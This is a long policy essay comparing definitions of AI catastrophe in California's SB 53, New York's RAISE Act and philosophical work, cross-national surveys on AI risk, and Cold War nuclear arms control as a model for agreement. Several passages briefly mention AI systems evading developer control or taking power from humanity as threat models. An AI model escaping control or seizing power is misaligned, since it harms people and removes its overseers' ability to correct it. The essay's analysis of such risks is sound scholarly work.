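Legislators have avoided the question of humanity's potential by counting casualties and money. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that develop frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

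- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that was publicly accessible anyway, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

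New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a model. The harm had to come about either through one of the same four kinds of weapon or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislators agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

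An official can apply these tests without any theory of human flourishing, but writing them still required choices about value. An earlier version of SB 53, analysed by the California State Assembly, required more than 100 casualties instead of more than 50. Philosophers use far higher thresholds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people, two million times California's number, or has "comparable negative moral significance".

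The threshold is probably the least contentious of these choices. Like a speed limit, it is somewhat arbitrary, but people with different values can accept it and know what it requires. The kinds of harm that a law leaves out matter more. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, in 60 separate conversations, SB 53 would probably not count them, because they did not happen in a single incident. A loss of freedom, however large, does not count by itself either.

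### Three scenarios

The differences are easier to see when each definition has to deal with the same events.

In one scenario, a terrorist group engineers a virus with expert help from a frontier model and releases it. The virus kills 200 million people, and the survivors rebuild within ten years.

*A lasting dictatorship.* One government uses AI that obeys it perfectly to watch everyone on earth and keep any opposition from forming. Few people die and nobody goes hungry, but a successful revolt is almost impossible.

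*A slow erosion of institutions.* Over thirty years, without any deadly event, officials in many democracies hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Elections continue but change very little, and voters can no longer tell who is responsible for anything.

| Definition | Engineered pandemic | Lasting dictatorship | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of all human beings | No | No | No |
| Bostrom | No, because humanity recovers | Yes, if it blocks technological maturity for good or wastes most of the possible value | Only if it permanently rules out a desirable future |
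| Ord | No, because humanity recovers | Yes, if the future it fixes has little or no value | Only if it ends in a permanent dystopia or collapse |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Not by itself, though it could be the final shock | Only if it leads to a collapse without recovery | Yes, if it weakens society until a shock causes such a collapse |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Yes | Only if it is morally comparable to 100 million deaths | Only if it is morally comparable to 100 million deaths |
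| SB 53 | Yes, if the model materially contributed | No | No |

The most factual definition covers none of the three scenarios, including the one that kills 200 million people. SB 53 measures the harm from one incident, so it covers the pandemic but not the dictatorship. Bostrom and Ord exclude the pandemic and can include the dictatorship because they ask whether humanity could ever recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can cover all three, but only because they add an openly moral comparison to the number of deaths.

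New York's thresholds give the same results as California's here, whether the number is 50 or 100. Even a higher death toll would not necessarily bring the dictatorship under SB 53. If the regime killed ten thousand demonstrators with armed drones and officers closely supervised every attack, the massacre would fall outside the definition, because no model would have helped with one of the listed weapons, acted without human oversight or evaded its user's control. That exclusion is understandable in a state law that regulates companies, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty between governments.

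If the virus killed everyone, all the definitions would treat the pandemic as a catastrophe except the accumulative hypothesis, which describes a slower route to a similar end. The slow erosion is the hardest case because people must judge what the institutions were for before they can say how much has been lost.

### Control by whom

Whether people have lost control of an AI system is partly a technical question. They have lost control if they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system, and engineers can test for some of the signs. But this definition doesn't specify which people. SB 53 mentions the developer and the user, and in the dictatorship scenario the user is a tyrant whose AI always obeys.

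An AI that obeys a tyrant is safe in one respect, because it will not pursue goals that nobody gave it. For everyone except the tyrant, it may be as dangerous as a system that nobody controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore distinguish two risks: an AI with goals of its own could take power from humanity, or a group could use an obedient AI to dominate the world. Methods that make AI more obedient reduce the first risk but may increase the second, since an obedient system is more useful to a would-be dictator. They also warn of preventive war. If a state expects its rival's AI to bring total domination, it has a reason to attack before the system is ready, even if the rival would never have used it that way.

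Two rival governments can agree that every powerful AI system should be under some human's control, even if neither approves of the other's constitution, because a system that obeyed nobody would threaten them both. But this agreement would not protect either government from systems that obey the other. A government that fears its rival more than it fears an accident would also want limits on what states may do with AI, and would have good reason to call these limits a matter of safety.

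People can also lose control of AI while keeping the formal power to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route in which AI becomes useful for so many tasks that it displaces people from paid work, until they cannot afford basic necessities. This is difficult to prevent at the source because people want AI for the same usefulness that causes the danger. By the end, a government might still be able to switch the systems off, but doing so would stop its hospitals and food deliveries. Whether the government has lost control then depends on how much harm it could be expected to accept in order to shut them down.

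### The charge that "safety" hides choices

Some AI ethicists think the word "safety" itself hides contested questions about values. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made this criticism in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (*Science*, 2023). According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the dominant technical agenda cannot settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern such a powerful technology, and that safety work must take account of the values of many groups. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls this a sociotechnical approach, in which researchers study the risks of an AI system together with the social systems around it.

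Other critics add that concern about future catastrophes distracts from present harms. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf finds it contradictory to claim that future AI is dangerous enough to regulate but existing harms are not serious enough. She argues that if we cannot prevent algorithmic discrimination today, we are poorly prepared to trace the more complicated effects of later systems. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how a network of researchers, career advisers, online forums and prize competitions made one view of AI safety dominant in debates on regulation.

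The critics are right that the narrow meaning of "safety" is a choice, because officials have used broader ones. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated preventing discrimination and bias as part of safety. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asking governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety covers any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that lines between such efforts are arbitrary. Opponents of the broad meaning consider it a political manoeuvre. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana accuses its supporters of deliberately confusing the survival of civilisation with the question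 of whom an image generator depicts.

Neither side of the debate over common ground can settle it by choosing a definition of safety. States that disagree about fairness and privacy will disagree about safety if it includes those values, and limiting safety to mass death makes agreement easy but covers much less. It is more useful to ask whether states agree about each particular harm.

This suggests a reply to Lazar and Nelson. People with very different values can agree on a core of safety while disputing its edges. An AI-designed plague falls in the core, while the slow erosion of democracy falls at an edge. The line between them isn't arbitrary if it is meant to mark where agreement stops. But treating it as the line between important and unimportant harms would be misleading, and the critics' warning is justified here. A person wrongly imprisoned because of a software error has suffered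 a severe harm even if states never agree on how to prevent it.

Whether work on AI safety displaces attention to present harms, as critics charge, is partly a question of fact. A treaty on AI and biological weapons would not stop any country from passing a privacy law, but ministers and researchers have limited time, and work on one subject can leave less time for another. How much this happens depends on budgets and timetables, which nobody can infer from a definition of catastrophe.

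### Value-free and value-shared definitions

The common-ground claim requires only a *value-shared* definition of catastrophe, in which the parties make the same judgement about the cases that matter to them. It doesn't require a *value-free* definition, one that uses no evaluative ideas at all. So the claim can still hold even though every definition that covers more than extinction involves some judgement of value. Law routinely relies on shared judgements. People have to evaluate an injury to call it "serious", but they rarely disagree that a broken spine is serious and a scratch is not.

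Being factual and being shared are different properties, and Bostrom's work contains examples of every combination.

| | Mainly a factual test | Needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone would call it a catastrophe | Every human being dies. | A few people live in misery in a ruined environment, while powerful technology lies unused. |
| People disagree about whether it is a catastrophe | Humanity lives on but never reaches technological maturity. | People use technology to change human nature fundamentally. |

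The common-ground claim depends on the top row, including the case on the right. Bostrom expected general agreement that such a miserable existence would be a catastrophe if nothing reversed it, and it is hard to think of a government that would object. The case at the bottom left shows why a factual definition isn't enough.

Parts of the harder scenarios may belong in the top row too. Governments that cannot agree on what a dictatorship is may still agree that no other state should use AI to rule them. A one-party state would not regard the decline of competitive elections as a catastrophe, but its leaders might be as alarmed as democratic leaders if officials could no longer understand or reverse the decisions of their own AI systems. A definition could include these two outcomes and leave out the rest.

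Negotiators might choose definitions that serve their own interests. Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk has itself become a form of international competition. On this account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling it, the European emphasis on ethics extends Europe's expertise in regulation, and China's description of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong concludes that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary.

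States' self-interest would be a serious problem for a definition that tried to cover every risk, but it is less of a problem for a short list of outcomes that each government already wants to avoid for its own reasons. A government may prefer a definition because it helps the country's companies and still sincerely fear a pandemic. Its interests are more likely to show in which outcomes it tries to keep off the list.

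## What surveys show about differences between countries

A government could more easily commit to avoiding a short list of outcomes if its citizens feared them. If the common-ground claim is right, people in different cultures should also disagree less about AI catastrophes than about how AI should treat people. Researchers have surveyed very large numbers of people on each subject, but have seldom asked the same people about both.

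### Forty million decisions about self-driving cars

In June 2016 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. They report over 2.3 million participants in their manuscript.

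Each session had 13 dilemmas. A program varied nine features, including the number of people in danger, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With so many answers, the team could estimate how much each feature mattered on its own. For example, participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, which means they chose the young about three times in four. The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing the young over the old, people over pets, and more lives over fewer.

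The team then took the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and grouped those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- *Western:* North America and many European countries.
- *Eastern:* many East Asian countries, including China and Japan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- *Southern:* Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

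The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern participants also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and had a weaker preference for people over pets. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives than people in collectivistic cultures. Awad and colleagues thought this last difference could be an important obstacle to a universal ethics for machines.

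The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not how much they differ. Before grouping the countries, the team rescaled every preference to have the same spread, so a small difference on one feature counted as much as a large difference on another.

The same website offered the trolley problem, in which a runaway wagon will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people. On average across the countries, 81% would divert the wagon to a track where it kills one worker, 72% would divert it if that worker's body stops the wagon, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In all 42 countries, including China, the first choice was the most accepted and the last the least, but people in some countries were much more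 willing than those in others to sacrifice anyone. Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese were among the least willing in the East. A study that compares only the United States with China will therefore exaggerate the difference between West and East.

Both studies relied on visitors to a popular website. In the trolley study, about a third of the participants were young men with a college education. The Moral Machine also assigned people to countries by their internet address, so a Chinese visitor who used a foreign server would be counted under another country. Still, countries that are culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also gave answers more similar to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). That is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show what share of a whole population would agree.

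A more damaging criticism of the Moral Machine is that it gave people no option to treat everyone equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly divided 2,352 Americans and Britons into two groups. The first group had two options, as in the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The second group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% chose that. In a follow-up with American participants, the car still had to kill someone but could ignore personal features. Large majorities wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% still preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

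Much of the disagreement about whose life counts for more may therefore come from forcing people to rank lives. But Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so we don't know whether people in the other two clusters would also have chosen equality. Which pedestrian should die is also a very detailed ethical question. An equally detailed question about safety would be whom a country should sacrifice to stop an AI disaster, and pollsters don't usually ask that.

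### Fear of AI and fear of catastrophe

More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) quoted in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, shows a similar regional pattern, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

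These answers are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophe. Someone can be nervous about AI because of unemployment, or love AI products and still think that losing control of AI would be a disaster. Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Asterisk adds that in a country that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, fear and optimism can look the same to an outsider. For example, a worker who rushes to learn AI for fear of losing a job would look like an enthusiast.

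Other large surveys are general in the same way. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, but people who distrust AI may expect it to make mistakes, take their jobs or end the world. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

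Politico's September 2026 poll covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. An average of 12% thought it almost inevitable, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

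American poll results vary with the question asked. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm. A year earlier, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Two thirds of adults thought it likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies built it without proper safeguards, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* by the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its question assumed that the safeguards were missing. The concern in the Quinnipiac poll also doesn't show that people expect AI to threaten human survival, since they can be concerned about an outcome they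 think unlikely.

The best evidence on Chinese views of extinction risk covers only elite students. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) lowest among the possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Yet 60.7% believed that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

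The ranking doesn't show that the students care less about human survival than Americans do. They could rate extinction as the worst possible outcome and still think nuclear war is a more likely cause. In terms of the five levels of agreement, they may accept the first (the outcome is bad) but doubt the second (the risk is real). Most polls on AI and extinction measure how likely or worrying people think it is, on the assumption that they want to prevent it. These polls therefore can't confirm that survival is a shared value, and low worry in one country doesn't refute it.

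Support weakens when people have to choose a policy. In the six countries in Politico's poll, 45.1% to 50.8% of people wanted to slow AI down to reduce the risks, and 30.6% to 39.8% wanted more powerful models for their benefits, Vesti.az reports. Among Donald Trump's voters, 44% wanted to slow down, while 40% said the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that brought more risk. Americans prefer slowing AI to stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), so a poll that offers only a halt will make the public look less cautious than it is. The Chinese student survey cites another Chinese poll in which 27.4% favoured a pause. That is well below Politico's figures, but a pause is a stronger measure than a slowdown, and the polls come from different years.

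People who agree on a policy may still not trust the same government to carry it out. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI. The median across countries was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI.

### Differences within countries

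To compare the public's views on ethics and catastrophe fairly, we need to know how much people differ within each country as well as between countries. One measure is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between countries. It is 0% if every country has the same proportion of yes answers, and 100% if everyone in some countries says yes and everyone in the others says no. For two countries with equal weight,

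share between countries = (half the gap)² ÷ (m × (1 − m)),

where m is the average proportion of yes answers. If 85% of Chinese people and 45% of Americans say that AI does more good than harm, half the gap is 0.20 and m is 0.65. The share is then 0.04 ÷ 0.2275, or about 18%. For Politico's poll, the lowest and highest countries give an upper limit.

| Opinion | Countries | Who agrees | Share of variation between countries |
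|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | Six Western countries | 55% to 65% | At most about 1% |
| AI development should slow down | Six Western countries | 45.1% to 50.8% | At most about 0.3% |
| AI is more beneficial than harmful | China and the United States | More than 85% and less than 45% | At least about 18% |

In the six Western countries, nearly all the disagreement about extinction is between people who live in the same country. If every country were split 60 to 40, the countries would have identical results, but each government could still find millions of voters for either policy. The figures on catastrophe and slowing down come only from Western countries, so they leave the main question open. The large gap between China and the United States on AI in general is a reason to expect more variation if pollsters also asked Chinese people about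 extinction.

Individual disagreement was also large in the Moral Machine. Even though participants strongly preferred to spare the young, about a quarter of choices spared the old. Nearly 493,000 participants gave details such as age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues found that these made little difference, and that no group leaned the opposite way from the rest. So on both ethics and extinction, the groups' opinions resemble each other more than individuals' opinions do.

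AI researchers who work in the same country can disagree almost completely about the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Both have spent much of their careers in the United States. In the paper's survey of experts, those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Differences between countries could therefore partly reflect what researchers have read, and might shrink as researchers read the same work.

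Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. In one version of a question, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. In another version, which specified human inability to control AI as the cause, it was 10%. The second version describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely, yet even among experts the median estimate was twice as high.

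In a 2016 survey, Grace's team compared AI researchers by the country where they had taken their first degree. The researchers estimated how long it would be before there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 28 years among those who had studied in China and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States. But these estimates concern only timing, and someone who expects such machines soon may still think them harmless.

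More recent evidence on Chinese researchers' views of the danger is mostly second-hand. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. One said Chinese companies just wanted to make money from AI. Several Europeans were similarly sceptical and contrasted their views with Silicon Valley's. The paper calls these comparisons speculative, but they suggest the divide may be between Silicon Valley and everyone else rather than between China and the West. They also suggest that the Chinese scientists who have signed joint warnings with Western colleagues may not be typical of their field.

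### Asking the same people about both

The most useful surveys for the common-ground claim ask the same people about both ethics and catastrophe. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) did this with German and Chinese participants, who rated how risky various developments would be on a scale with a maximum of 100. AI that supervises private life scored 72.7 among the Germans and 40.0 among the Chinese. The Chinese participants also gave AI surpassing human intelligence a score of 40.0, and every one of them who rated the misuse of AI by criminals chose the maximum.

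This fits the idea that misuse is easier to agree on than privacy, but the evidence is weak. Complete agreement is much more likely in a small group than in a large one. The Germans also gave a risk score of 83.3 to AI increasing social justice, which sounds like a benefit, so some participants may have read the statements in unexpected ways. Translation makes such readings harder to avoid. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a question about AI safety might make a Chinese reader think of hackers and an English reader think of accidents.

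*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, also covers both subjects. One statement is that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. Another is that unchecked AI "could pose existential threats to humanity", and a third is a warning about "losing control over our lives" as AI makes more decisions. But people could agree with the third because a bank's software had refused them a loan, without having thought about an AI system that nobody could shut down. They could also agree that AI *could* threaten humanity while putting the chance at one in a million.

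Political pressure may also affect the answers. People in China might hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Censorship can also limit what they have heard about its dangers, so even their honest answers might be different if they had more information. The students, however, ranked surveillance as their biggest worry about AI, ahead of misinformation and existential risk, which is some evidence that fear of the authorities does not fully determine people's answers.

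## Nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union

A population can fear a catastrophe for decades without its government signing an agreement to prevent it. People who expect governments to sign one usually point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, free speech and elections, but after a failed first attempt, they made a series of agreements to lower the risk of nuclear war.

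### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch offered to give them up on these terms:

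- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect everything else.
- Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it needed to know more than anyone who might try to cheat.
- States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its veto in the Security Council to protect an offender.
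- The system would begin in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the controls were working.

International ownership would have made cheating easier for inspectors to recognise, because any dangerous plant run by a government would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. Baruch wanted punishment without debate because he thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months.

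A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department developed most of the plan with its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch added the penalties and the rule on vetoes.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and only then discuss enforcement. He insisted on keeping the veto. According to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador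 in Moscow, cabled home that the proposal obscured the basic issue of inspection.

The Soviet position later softened, at least in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Stalin's papers how a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, but only within the Security Council, where he had a veto. By then his crash programme to build a bomb had been running for over a year. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

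The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control atomic weapons, even though both governments condemned them and the danger was clearly real after Hiroshima. They had reached the first two of the five levels of agreement but disagreed about the sacrifices required, and each government proposed a plan under which the other would take the first risk. The United States was bringing its troops home and relied on its bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to an international body at a time when most UN members sided with Washington.

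None of these objections concerned fairness, privacy or religion, but the difference between the political systems still mattered. Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, concluded after a private talk with a Soviet diplomat that no understanding based on trust was possible between the two "systems of government". Secrecy was part of the reason, because a government that hides famines and prison camps loses more by admitting inspectors than one whose newspapers already print much of what an inspector would see.

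### Agreements after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Over the next ten years they agreed to much less than the Baruch Plan had proposed.

| Agreement | What the superpowers gave up | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | Operators sent regular test messages |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side used its own instruments |
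| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Passing nuclear weapons to other states, or helping them to build any | International inspectors visited civilian plants, but only in states that had renounced the bomb |
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Adding to their launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Each side used its own satellites |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile defences for the whole country | Each side used its own satellites |

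The hotline was a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded cables to a Western Union bicycle messenger. The hotline was a teleprinter line because written messages were harder to misunderstand than speech. The two governments could use it without trusting each other or agreeing on any other subject.

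The test ban left out underground explosions because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. Instruments abroad could detect a test in the atmosphere, but they often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to suspicious sites. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three. So the negotiators banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened people in many countries. It did not slow the arms race much, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

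The ABM Treaty limited missile defences to discourage a first strike. If each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, neither would gain by attacking first. But a side with a good missile defence might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

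*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why so many of these agreements relied on monitoring from a distance. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but inspectors who enter a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, no deal is possible. Most Cold War agreements therefore covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

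Their model gives a condition for a deal that can hold without inspections. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, a state will keep its promise when

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side's intelligence catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for complying. G is how much better off the state is with the new weapon than facing punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt.

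Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is then 4. If satellites detect half of all attempts, the left side is 5.5 and the agreement holds. If they detect one in twenty, the left side is 1.45, so cheating is worthwhile and the agreement fails, even though both states would be better off with it. With these figures, intelligence has to detect at least one attempt in three for the agreement to hold.

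Sceptics argue that detecting violations achieves little if nobody acts on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) holds that Washington usually avoids confronting violators, to protect the negotiations, and keeps its own promises long after its opponents have stopped keeping theirs. The case of a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk partly supports this. American satellites found it under construction in 1983, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union denied the violation for years. In 1989, however, the Soviet government admitted it and agreed to take the radar down, so the checks did work, though slowly. The 1972 biological weapons treaty had no comparable means of checking.

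Some of the limits did not last long after the Cold War. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and states have since abandoned several later treaties, including the ban on intermediate-range missiles, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in verification under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons.

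### Locks on warheads

A government can also help make a rival's weapons safer without a treaty. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. Members of a congressional committee had inspected American bases there in 1960 and found that control over some weapons was dangerously weak. The historian Leopoldo Nuti describes this finding as one reason for concern in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017).

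That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the new locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. American officials had a selfish reason to share the idea, since a missile launched by a Soviet officer acting without orders would have killed as many Americans as one launched on Khrushchev's orders. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is hard to know how much American hints contributed to them.

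In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this episode and several later ones, and argues that how much rivals can share depends partly on the technology. A speech can convey the general idea of a coded lock, but help with a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, and they may reveal secrets about the weapons they are trying to protect. Rivals therefore need well-established contacts between their scientists before they can share the more complex methods.

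The American experience with China shows that contact is not always enough to sustain cooperation. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how scientific exchanges followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and how cooperation on nuclear science, power and safety began soon after. China was a latecomer and eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories met during the 1990s, but American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the exchanges before they developed into anything like the later work with Russia.

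Ding's argument suggests that rivals could easily share the idea of an AI safety test or a list of warning signs. A method that makes a model more reliable is harder to share, because it may also make the model more useful to an army. Locks on warheads mostly avoided this problem, although a general who trusts the locks may feel safer keeping more weapons ready to fire.

### How scientists spread arms control

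In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. The eleven signatories, who included the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, admitted that most of them were not neutral in the Cold War. They wrote, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest," and asked people to think as members of a species whose survival was in doubt.

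The manifesto called for scientists to meet, and 22 of them met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The group included Americans, Soviet citizens and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. The Pugwash conferences that followed were an early form of track II dialogue, in which experts talk without officially representing their governments. The conferences sometimes produced specific proposals. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested sealed seismic stations that could record underground explosions without foreign staff. Khrushchev accepted a few of these stations in principle, which helped the negotiations, but the two sides still disagreed because the Americans also wanted inspectors.

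In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists around 1960, including Thomas Schelling and Jerome Wiesner. Earlier campaigners had mostly wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The new group assumed that both sides would keep them, and proposed limits on those that made a surprise attack more tempting. Kennedy brought several of its members into his administration, and others explained the group's theory to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences and similar meetings.

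Missile defence is Adler's most important example. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limiting it in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant and, by McNamara's account, replied that defence was moral and attack was immoral. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty five years later. According to Adler, Soviet leaders had come to accept the American theory that a defence could make war more likely.

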